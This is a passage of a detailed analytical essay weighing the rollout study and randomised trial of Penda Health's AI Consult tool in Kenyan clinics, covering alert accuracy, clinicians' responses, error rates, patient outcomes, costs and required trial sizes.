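Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the red alerts, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified, which seems odd because clinicians followed at least some of the advice in 76.8% of the alerts. A flow diagram in the trial paper shows where the unjustified ratings came from.

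| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel considered it justified | Panel considered it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In most of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed only part of the advice. The 17-month-old with diarrhoea in the rollout study shows how this can happen. The clinician removed the antibiotic but apparently skipped the advice to teach the parent the signs of dehydration. The child got much of the benefit, but a strict reviewer could mark the decision as unjustified.

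The panel seems to have been strict. Clinicians rejected 206 pieces of advice that the panel had rated safe and appropriate, and 17 that it had rated unsafe or inappropriate. The panel accepted only 18 refusals in total. If those included all 17 refusals of bad advice, it accepted at most one refusal of good advice. But clinicians sometimes have reasons that they don't type, such as a patient who can't afford another test. So 71.6% probably overestimates how often clinicians decided wrongly, though it still suggests that a lot of sound advice went unused.

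The diagram also shows that clinicians at least partly followed 25 of the 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice, or 60%, compared with 78% of the safe advice. They fully followed about a fifth of each. Some of those who partly followed bad advice may have left out the dangerous part, and with only 42 cases the 60% could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The result is still worrying because Penda relies on its clinicians to catch the model's mistakes, and they completely rejected fewer than half of them.

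### Good and bad advice in version 1

Agweyu and colleagues had already raised this concern in their study of version 1, which gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Physicians who reviewed the records found harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of them (58%). When the clinician's own plan was risky, the tool's advice led to a safer one in only 22% of visits. The researchers concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

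That conclusion probably goes too far. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that the model had usually failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then kept the plan would appear to have followed harmful advice. Following helpful advice meant changing the plan, and in 62% of visits clinicians made no changes because of the tool. A tendency to stick with the original plan could explain much of the gap. Clinicians also kept a risky plan in 362 visits despite helpful advice from the model.

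The reviewers found inventions or misreadings less often, in 50 responses (3.4%). Many involved local shorthand or drug names. In one, the model read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Nearly all the responses (99%) at least mostly followed local guidelines, but so did at least 101 of the 115 responses with harmful advice. A response of several paragraphs can follow the guidelines on most points and still recommend the wrong drug.

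Penda's own reviewers rated version 1 much more favorably. Korom and colleagues describe an internal audit of 100 randomly chosen cases, one of which had too little documentation to assess. The reviewers gave 85 of the other 99 responses one of the top two scores and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses really contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000. The audit may have covered different kinds of response, but Penda's team was probably also more lenient. If Penda counted only major safety concerns, which the outside physicians found in 2.5% of responses, the chance of finding none would be about 8%, and the two reviews would be easier to reconcile.

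### False alarms and false reassurance

The rollout study allows a different check on version 2. For each category, Korom and colleagues grouped visits, including those in shadow mode, by the colour of the tool's last response and compared the share in which physicians found an error.

| Category | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
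| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red visits had more than twice the diagnostic error rate of green ones, so the colours were informative about diagnosis. But physicians found no diagnostic error in 54% of red visits, so those alerts look like false alarms. They also found a diagnostic error in about one in five green visits, where a clinician would have seen a reassuring tick. False reassurance was more common for treatment, with errors in a third of green visits. For tests, the colours did not help distinguish visits with errors from those without.

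The first alert in a visit may be more accurate than the table suggests. The table uses the final colour, so if a clinician saw a correct red alert and fixed the problem, the visit would usually no longer count as red. The alerts that stayed red would therefore include a larger share that clinicians had good reason to reject. The table could also overstate accuracy, because a red alert in a visit with an error may have been about something else.

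The number of visits of each colour matters as much as the error rates. The following split per 1,000 visits is a rough estimate based on the margins of error around the diagnosis figures.

| Final colour for diagnosis | Visits | With a diagnostic error | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 50 | 60 |
| Yellow | 470 | 170 | 300 |
| Green | 420 | 90 | 330 |

More than half of the diagnostic errors were in yellow visits, and green visits had more errors than red ones. A clinician who read only the red alerts would see a warning in just 50 of the 310 visits with a diagnostic error. Reading the yellow alerts too would raise this to 220, but 300 of the 470 yellow alerts were in visits without a diagnostic error. Njeri opened a yellow alert that mattered a great deal. But it isn't unreasonable for a colleague to skip yellow alerts on a busy afternoon, because most of them won't lead to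 a better diagnosis.

### How far physicians agree with each other

These error rates depend on the judgement of the physicians, who often disagreed. When two of them scored the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the category (1 would be perfect agreement). Their scores for tests, diagnosis and treatment differed by at least two points on the five-point scale in roughly a third of visits.

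If one physician marks a diagnostic error in a visit, the chance that a second will also mark one is 47%. If the first finds no error, the chance that the second will find one is 24%. These figures are calculated as κ + (1 − κ)*p* and (1 − κ)*p*, where κ is 0.23 and *p*, the share of visits in which a typical physician finds a diagnostic error, is about 0.31.

The matching figures for the tool are 46% for a red alert and 21% for a green one, so these two colours predicted a physician's verdict on the diagnosis about as well as another physician's verdict did. Some of the "false alarms" are presumably real errors that one physician missed. Yellow was much less informative, since the error rate was 35% in yellow visits and 31% overall.

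The comparison makes the tool look slightly better than it is. Penda's prompt and the physicians' instructions share some rules, such as treating an unlisted anaemia as a mistake, which makes agreement more likely. And because physicians agree with each other so little, agreeing with one as often as another physician does is an easy standard to meet.

### Getting clinicians to respond

In the first weeks of the rollout, 35–40% of visits ended with the tool's last response red in at least one category, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to about 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and was still about 40% for the others.

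Penda had made two changes. In February, engineers fixed the slow responses and the unreliable pop-ups that may have hidden the warnings about the infant who died. From March, Penda coached its clinicians to use the alerts. A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback, and managers praised clinicians and clinics that used it well. Penda also told clinicians how often they left visits in red compared with their colleagues, which surprised many of them. Because the repairs and the coaching came so close together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

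Comparing visits with and without the tool helps separate the effect of the alerts from corrections clinicians would have made anyway. At the end of the study, 35% of visits with the tool began with a red alert and 20% ended with one, a drop of about four-tenths. Without the tool, 45–50% began in red and 40% ended in red, a drop of about one-sixth. The comparison is rough because a visit can also turn red later, but it suggests that clinicians who saw the alerts fixed many problems they would otherwise have left.

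The improvement was uneven. The clinicians with the lowest rates of leaving visits in red went from 20% to almost none. Those with the highest rates began leaving more visits in red again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally lost interest. Coaching evidently doesn't work on everyone, and uninterested clinicians' patients may most need a second check.

Penda should also be wary of treating zero unresolved red alerts as ideal. Some red alerts are wrong, so a clinician who resolves every one must sometimes follow bad advice or type extra details until the alert goes away. In the survey at the end of the rollout, one clinician described getting red alerts for prescribing injections to vomiting patients, even after recording that the patients couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician should ignore such an alert, but that would count against them in Penda's rankings.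 Asking clinicians for a one-line reason whenever they reject a red alert would help Penda tell good refusals from careless ones. With such reasons, the trial's panel would also have had more than the notes to judge.

### Alert fatigue and clinicians' complaints

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them. At Penda, 35% of visits begin in red, so a clinician who sees five or six patients an hour will get a red alert for about two of them, plus any yellow ones. Penda had raised the threshold for red before the rollout, but some clinicians still asked for fewer prompts or complained that the tool exaggerated simple conditions.

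Other clinicians found the advice inconsistent. One wrote that "it keeps on changing the approach of management", which is predictable because the model has no memory of its earlier responses. Another complained of getting a red alert for incomplete treatment after recording a drug for immediate use. Several wanted closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines, and one named meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure as problem areas. These are all emergencies, so clinicians have little time to work out whether the tool or the guideline is right.

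All 36 clinicians who answered the survey questions about AI Consult nonetheless said it improved their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. More were "somewhat satisfied" with the tool (58%) than "very satisfied" (42%). But 21 of the 57 clinicians with the tool didn't respond, and those who found it annoying may have been less inclined to do so.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give a similar picture, but more of the data is missing. Clinicians approved of 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 12.5% of the 155,450 they received. Njeri's estimate that half the advice helps is compatible with these ratings, since clinicians may not bother to rate advice they don't need. The trend over time is more useful than the average. The share of ratings that were thumbs-down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later, as Penda adjusted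 the prompts.

Ratings for version 1 were even better. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians rated 31% of its responses and approved of 99.5% of those. Clinicians had to ask version 1 for help, which probably made them more grateful for it. The interviews were more mixed. Of the 42 staff who took part in the study, 14 described the advice as accurate most of the time, but four had seen it misidentify drugs, and some complained that it suggested medicines they couldn't get in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that such mistakes also made clinicians more likely to ignore good advice.

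### The time it takes

In the rollout study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. At that pace, a clinician with a full waiting room would see about one fewer patient an hour. Most of the extra time was in visits where the tool responded many times. Korom and colleagues believe clinicians spent that time dealing with alerts. The visits with many responses also had fewer treatment errors than similar visits without the tool.

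In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and any difference was probably no more than a minute. One explanation is that clinicians in the trial had no extra incentives to follow the advice, so they may have spent less time on it. The studies may also have measured visit length differently, and slow responses early in the rollout could have added to the delay. Of the 826 trial patients who completed a survey, 95% said the length of their visit was about right.

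Nine clinicians who used version 1 told Obong'o and colleagues that it could lengthen a visit, while 13 said it saved them from seeking a second opinion from a colleague. The time the tool takes should therefore be weighed against the time it saves, which the record software doesn't measure. A colleague may also give better advice than the tool, because a colleague can come and listen to a baby's heart.

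### Learning and loss of skill

Clinicians with AI Consult seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while the share for clinicians without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. For treatment, the first response comes before the tool has commented on the prescription, so a fall suggests that clinicians were writing better prescriptions unprompted.

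Longer notes don't fully explain the change. Clinicians with the tool wrote about 100 more characters per visit than those without it in the early weeks, and about 110 more at the end. Clinicians without the tool also began to write longer notes, perhaps by copying their colleagues, but their rate of initial red alerts hardly changed. Clinicians with the tool may still have learned which details the model checks for without otherwise changing their care.

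Korom and colleagues make the much stronger claim that clinicians avoided an important treatment error for every seven to ten patients, because the share of visits that began in red for treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. This counts every red alert as an error and every other colour as correct, but in their own results, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of red visits and 54% of yellow ones. If the first drafts improved from red to yellow, those rates imply one fewer error for every 50 to 70 patients. If they improved to green, it would be one for every 20 to 30. Either would still be a worthwhile gain from a few weeks of practice.

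Clinicians could also rely on the tool too much and lose skills they no longer use. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk in the trial paper and cite a study of specialists who used AI during colonoscopies. The first drafts by Penda's clinicians improved during the rollout, which suggests that they hadn't started to leave the checking to the tool. But the rollout lasted only 11 weeks, and the notes can't show whether clinicians were examining patients less carefully. A clinician who relies on an alert as a reminder to listen to a baby's heart may stop listening when there is no alert, which would be dangerous for babies with a heart defect and a normal pulse.

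Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence on the tool, and they found little research on what happens when clinicians lose access to such tools. Penda could test this fairly easily by switching clinicians who have used AI Consult for a year to shadow mode for a randomly chosen week and comparing their first drafts with their usual ones. An observer could also record how often they used a stethoscope. To protect patients, Penda could keep showing the most urgent alerts.

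### Newer models on Kenyan cases

Most of these results come from versions of GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice. The closest test of this is *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), which compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors on the same 507 written cases, taken from a collection by Kenyan nurses. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and DeepSeek-R1. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

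The models scored much higher than the doctors. For expert knowledge, the doctors averaged 2.76 and the models between 4.25 and 4.73. For including all the critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. The models also scored better on the severity of the harm their advice might cause.

The real gap in ability between the doctors and the models is probably smaller. More than half of the doctors had less than a year of experience. They wrote their answers by hand as practical advice to a nurse, and the typical answer was 100 words. The models had instructions to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer can cover more of the possible dangers, and its length may have shown the physicians that a model wrote it. Long answers are also less practical in a clinic, since reading 1,000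 words would take about four minutes of an 11-minute visit.

The physicians again often disagreed, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.55 depending on the question and the source of the answer, so small differences between the models are hard to interpret. The reasoning model o3 scored highest on most questions, but its lead was mostly within the margin of error. Penda had avoided reasoning models because they respond more slowly, and on this evidence it lost little in answer quality. But Mwaniki and colleagues ran their test in July and August 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger models.

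Korom and colleagues found another sign of progress when they had GPT-4.1 and o3 score the visits from the rollout study. On the quality of the history, each model's score was within one point of a physician's in about 87% of visits, compared with 78% for two physicians. This suggests that Penda could use a newer model to check many more notes than physicians have time to read. It doesn't prove that the models were better judges, because a consistent scorer tends to agree with an inconsistent one more often than two inconsistent scorers agree with each other.

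Neither test shows whether a newer model would choose better alerts. Mwaniki and colleagues asked for complete answers to written cases, whereas AI Consult has to decide from an unfinished note whether a problem is worth interrupting the clinician for. A model with more medical knowledge might flag more real errors, but also more minor faults. The 2,000 trial visits that Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release would allow a fairer test. Researchers could run a newer model on the same notes and have physicians compare its alerts with the originals, including the yellow ones.

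## Whether the tool reduced errors and improved patients' health

Korom and colleagues measured errors in the rollout study by having 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had AI Consult. The main comparison covers visits from 1 March 2025 onward, when the coaching began.

### Errors in the rollout study

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it.

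| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

These are useful improvements for a tool that costs a few cents a visit, although physicians still found treatment errors in about half of the visits that used it. The results for diagnosis and treatment hardly changed when Korom and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and similarities among each clinician's visits, but the reduction in testing errors was no longer clear.

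In the first month, when many alerts arrived late or not at all, the reductions in errors were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and either could have been due to chance. This is some evidence that the alerts caused the later improvement, since the same clinicians had the same tool in both periods but could use it better in the second.

Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of Penda's visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume the tool would help across all 400,000 visits. The study excluded more than a third of visits to the Nairobi clinics, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines, and in most of these the clinician types no notes for the tool to check. Counting only the 62% of visits that qualified lowers the estimates to about 14,000 visits for diagnostic errors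 and 18,000 for treatment errors.

The evidence is weakest for the most serious cases. Among visits the physicians rated as high acuity (urgent or severe), diagnostic errors were 14% less common with the tool, but the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer errors to 14% more.

### Faults closest to the boy's case

The physicians also marked the specific faults they found in each visit. Seven of the 25 kinds of fault were clearly less common with the tool, and none was clearly more common. Chance alone would produce about one clear difference among 25.

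The boy with the heart defect needed Njeri to examine his heart, recognise a second problem besides the cold, and send him to a specialist. The faults below are those that most closely match these steps, plus two others for comparison.

| Fault | Without the tool | With the tool | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant examination not documented | 45.2% | 34.3% | Yes |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% | No |
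| Needed referral missing | 14.5% | 12.6% | No |
| Needed escalation of care missing | 11.1% | 10.7% | No |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Inappropriate medicine prescribed | 59.4% | 52.3% | Yes |

AI Consult seems to have helped most with the examination, where its alert helped Njeri. The later steps barely changed. The result for additional diagnoses is surprising because Penda's prompt is so strict about them and OpenAI's showcase example is a missed anaemia. The data are compatible with between 10% fewer and 13% more missed diagnoses, so a large improvement is unlikely. The result for escalations is less certain, and a reduction of up to a fifth is possible.

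One explanation is that fuller notes and extra tests gave the physicians more errors to find. For example, an alert might lead a clinician to order a blood count, and the clinician might then overlook a low haemoglobin. The patient is no worse off than without the test, but the physicians can now see from the record that a diagnosis was missed. The tool may therefore have helped clinicians with additional diagnoses more than these figures suggest.

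### Better care or better notes

More often, fuller notes probably make the tool look better than it is. If an alert only leads a clinician to add an examination to the notes, the physicians will find one fewer fault, but the patient's care won't change. This probably explains part of the drop in undocumented examinations. Fuller notes can also affect the scores for diagnosis and treatment. If a clinician saw pus on the tonsils but didn't mention it, a diagnosis of tonsillitis looks unsupported and the antibiotic looks inappropriate.

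Korom and colleagues raise a related concern about using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 to rate the same kinds of errors. The models' ratings showed a 46% reduction in history errors, compared with 32% in the physicians' ratings, and a reduction of about 20% in treatment errors, compared with 13%. Clinicians who had spent weeks writing notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria may have learned to write notes that other OpenAI models also rate well, so the physicians' lower figures are safer to use.

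Better notes are still useful, especially if the patient returns and sees a different clinician. Wording also probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since removing metronidazole from a toddler's prescription, for example, changes what the child takes. To separate better notes from better care, an observer would have to sit in on a sample of visits and record what the clinician asked, examined and explained, which neither study did.

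### What patients reported

Among patients who answered Penda's follow-up calls during the main period, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians didn't have it. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). Most patients didn't answer, and those who did may have been doing better or worse than the rest.

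Unplanned return visits to Penda are a useful check because the clinics record them even if the patient doesn't answer the phone. Patients made such a return after 6.0% of visits with the tool and 6.2% of visits without it, practically no difference. They were also about as likely to go to another clinic or a pharmacist with the tool as without it.

Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of patients said they weren't better. Most patients had problems such as colds, sore throats and diarrhoea, which usually clear up even with the wrong medicine. Preventing thousands of errors may therefore make very few additional patients feel better a week later. Phone calls to patients also can't measure some of the benefit, such as less antibiotic resistance.

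### Treatment failure in the trial

The randomised trial was a stronger test than the rollout study of whether patients benefited. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them knew whether the clinician had AI Consult. Two members of the physician panel independently reviewed each possible treatment failure, and a third decided if they disagreed. The trial lost contact with only 90 people, while the rollout study had no phone report for most of its patients.

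Agweyu and colleagues found treatment failure in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08). The estimated effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

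Two things may have made the benefit look smaller than it was. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. The trial also began only four days after the rollout study ended. Unless clinicians stayed in the same groups in both studies, many in the trial's comparison group had just used AI Consult for 11 weeks. Their first drafts had improved during that time, and they probably kept some of that improvement.

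Missing patients could have had the opposite effect, making the tool look better than it was, if they were unusually likely to have had a treatment failure. The trial lost contact with 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the comparison group.

### Where the 23% figure comes from

The NPR story on Michigan Public's site reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio (1 − 0.77 = 0.23), so it is a decrease in the odds of failure, which are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. When failures are this rare, a 23% fall in the odds is nearly the same as a 23% fall in the rate, so describing it as a decrease in failures is only slightly inaccurate.

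Before adjustment, slightly more patients had failures with the tool than without it, at 21.7 per 1,000 compared with 20.2. The rate was lower with the tool only after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians.

Such a reversal is possible because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups had very different numbers of patients at each clinic. Kawangware had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while Pipeline had 90 with it and 585 without. The next table uses real patient numbers from two other clinics and invented failures.

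| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) |
| Umoja 1 | 7 of 723 (1.0%) | 2 of 310 (0.6%) |
| Both clinics | 23 of 1,124 (2.0%) | 35 of 1,398 (2.5%) |

In this example the tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the failure rate for the two clinics combined is higher with it. This happens because most patients seen with the tool are at Zimmerman, where failures are more common with or without AI. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic largely corrects it by comparing patients with others at the same clinic.

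Differences between clinicians can also affect the results. If one clinician with the tool saw 300 patients and had 20 failures, while most colleagues saw about 80 and had one or two, that clinician's patients would strongly influence the raw total. The statistical model would give them less weight because it treats them partly as repeated information about one person. It can't compare the clinician's results with and without the tool, because each clinician was in only one group.

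The adjusted figure is the better guide, and Agweyu and colleagues adjusted the trial's other main outcomes in the same way, so they don't seem to have chosen the method to get a favourable result here. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves more caution than one visible in the raw numbers. They also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The paper doesn't report how many failures each clinic had, which would show where the reversal came from.

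### Notes, diagnoses and missed conditions in the trial

The panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated 2,000 of the trial's visits, and they rated care clearly higher with the tool than without it. The adjusted odds ratios for a higher rating were 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the note. If 50% of diagnoses without the tool reached a certain rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would imply that about 64% reached it with the tool.

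This supports the rollout study's findings, and it involved different physicians and was done without OpenAI. It has the same weakness, though, because the panel judged what clinicians had typed or copied from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues say they hid the clinician's group from the panel when it judged treatment failures, but they don't say whether they did so for the notes.

The trial also tracked high blood pressure, malnutrition and type 2 diabetes separately. As with the boy's heart defect, a patient with one of these conditions may have come in for something else, and the clinician has to notice a sign of the second problem. Clinicians with the tool did not clearly do better with any of the three conditions.

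- **High blood pressure.** Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08). Of those with a new diagnosis, 17% started treatment with the tool and 24% without it, another difference that could be due to chance.
- **Malnutrition.** Clinicians diagnosed it in 49 of 130 children under five with the tool (38%) and 43 of 120 without it (36%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64).
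- **Diabetes.** Only 5.1% of at-risk patients with the tool and 5.8% without it had a test for diabetes.

The malnutrition result is the most worrying. The 250 children were about one in nine of the under-fives in the trial, so they were presumably the ones whose measurements suggested malnutrition. If so, more than 60% of those in the tool's group went home without the diagnosis, although the prompt calls for a red alert when a clinician omits it. Either the model often failed to follow this instruction or clinicians often ignored the alert. Either would also be a problem for the next baby with a heart defect, because the prompt is much less explicit about an infant's pulse than about malnutrition.

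The numbers are small, and the confidence interval does not rule out a real improvement in malnutrition diagnoses. But the rollout study also found no reduction in missed additional diagnoses. Together, the results suggest that AI Consult is better at improving care for the problem a patient came in with than at helping clinicians diagnose a second one.

### Cost and antibiotic spending

Average spending on antibiotics in the trial was $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment, the estimated saving was 15 cents per patient (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). This is nearly four times the model's cost of four US cents, though the low end of the interval is about equal to that cost.

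Agweyu and colleagues decided to examine spending only after the trial had ended, and they compared several kinds of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the saving could be due to chance. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to similar shares of feverish patients with the tool (76%) and without it (79%). Those with the tool may have chosen cheaper antibiotics or prescribed fewer to patients without a fever.

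The four-cent figure also excludes software development, support and the staff time that Penda spent on coaching. The savings may not go to the organisation that pays for the tool. Penda has pharmacies in its clinics, so cheaper prescriptions save money for patients and insurers but probably reduce Penda's sales. The calculation would be simpler for a health ministry that buys both the medicines and the software.

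### Why the trial could not count a catch like the boy's

The tool's group in the trial included 260 children under one. If they had undiagnosed moderate or severe heart defects at the rate assumed earlier for Penda's feverish infants, three per 1,000, the expected number with a defect would be about 0.8 (260 × 0.003). If clinicians could find two-thirds of these defects after an alert, the expected number of diagnoses would be about 0.5. If they would have listened to half of the hearts without an alert, the alerts would account for about 0.26 extra diagnoses. Fewer than one in four trials of this size would include even one such diagnosis.

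The comparison group had 231 infants, so it too would probably have included at most one with an undiagnosed defect. That child would count as a treatment failure only if something went wrong within 14 days and the parents reported it. If the boy had been in this group and had gone home with a diagnosis of a cold, his fever and stuffy nose would probably have cleared up. His parents would have told the research assistant that he was better, and the trial would have recorded his treatment as a success even though the clinician had missed his heart defect.

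Catching the boy's heart defect could even have counted against the tool, because if a specialist had then admitted him to hospital within two weeks, the panel would have had to decide whether this was an unplanned escalation of care. His case would therefore have added little or nothing to the tool's score, even though the catch may have mattered more to his health than anything that happened to the other infants mattered to theirs.

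A study designed to count such catches would need to be much larger. If the alerts add one diagnosis per 1,000 infants, the group with the tool would need 10,000 infants to produce ten extra diagnoses. Infants made up 5.3% of the trial's patients, so at that share the group would need about 190,000 patients. A study of infants only would need far fewer patients, but it would have to follow them for a year or more and confirm the defects with heart scans.

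### How many patients a larger trial would need

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was a very ambitious target because many treatment failures are unrelated to mistakes in the notes, and clinicians often ignored the alerts that might have prevented the others.

Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Michigan Public's version of the story doesn't explain the number, but a standard formula gives an idea of where it may come from. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold, each group needs about

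*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the event rates in the two groups. If treatment failure really fell from 2.0% to 1.55%, as an odds ratio of 0.77 implies, the formula gives about 13,300 patients per group. Multiplying by 1.5, the trial's own allowance for similarities among each clinician's patients, gives a total of about 40,000. This is far below 139,000.

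Deaths and hospital admissions are much rarer, at about 0.37% in the comparison group. For the same odds ratio, the formula gives a total of 144,000 patients, without adjusting for similarities among patients. Mateen's figure of 139,000 is close to that, so it probably refers to these serious events, which PATH had considered studying in a larger trial, rather than to treatment failure as a whole.

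Even 40,000 patients may be too few to detect an effect on treatment failure, because a 23% reduction looks optimistic. The tool prevented about 13% of treatment errors in the rollout study. If such errors caused half of all treatment failures, which is a generous assumption, preventing 13% of them would reduce failures by only about 6%. Detecting that would take more than 500,000 patients. A trial of 9,000 was therefore very likely to find no clear difference even if AI Consult worked as well as it seemed to in the rollout study. The two studies are consistent, but the trial can't confirm that fewer errors led to healthier patients.

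### How the researchers and others read the results

Agweyu and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The medical reference service epocrates quotes Mateen as saying that turning better decisions into measurable patient benefit is "much more challenging, particularly in everyday primary care". In the NPR story, Mateen still predicts an "important incremental effect" from giving clinicians better information. This prediction may be right, but the trial doesn't provide evidence of such an effect.

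In *Takeaway*, a commentary for the Georgian Medical Journal's news service, Pkhakadze (2026) says the trial showed no benefit over standard care. This is an overstatement if it includes the quality of diagnoses and treatment plans, and the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit to patients' health. But Pkhakadze is right that a capable model doesn't guarantee better health and that negative results deserve investigation.

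Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, called it important because it went beyond simulated tests, according to Michigan Public. Chen is more excited about using AI to expand access to care, for example by drafting notes so that clinicians have time for more patients. The trial didn't test this, and AI Consult doesn't save clinicians typing but, if anything, leads them to write more.

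epocrates suggests that future trials may need to measure the process of care or combine several outcomes, because clinical events are so rare. This makes sense for a tool that covers every kind of illness. But if researchers measure only what clinicians write, they will again have trouble separating better care from better notes. Tests ordered, medicines dispensed and diagnoses confirmed by a specialist would be more convincing, and clinics could collect much of this from existing records.

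### Clinics unlike Penda's

Agweyu and colleagues think AI Consult might help more in clinics with fewer resources, because Penda's audits and training had already raised its standards. This is plausible, but Penda still seems to have had plenty of room to improve, since physicians in the rollout study found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool. Clinics with fewer resources may make more errors but also be less able to correct them.

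AI Consult needs a computer in the consulting room, a reliable internet connection and a clinician who types during the visit. Many of its suggestions also depend on a nearby laboratory or pharmacy. A rural public clinic may have none of these. The rollout study's best results also came after coaching that another clinic might not be able to afford.

In the University of Birmingham's announcement, the researchers say the findings need separate evaluation in places where standards of care are already high. In richer countries, the tool would probably help less with heart defects because newborn checks are better.

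The results also may not apply to Penda's own sickest patients. The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral on arrival, so an infant with dangerously low oxygen, like the one who died during the rollout, might not have been enrolled. It also excluded people who couldn't or wouldn't take follow-up calls, and some of them may have been the least able to come back if the clinician missed something.
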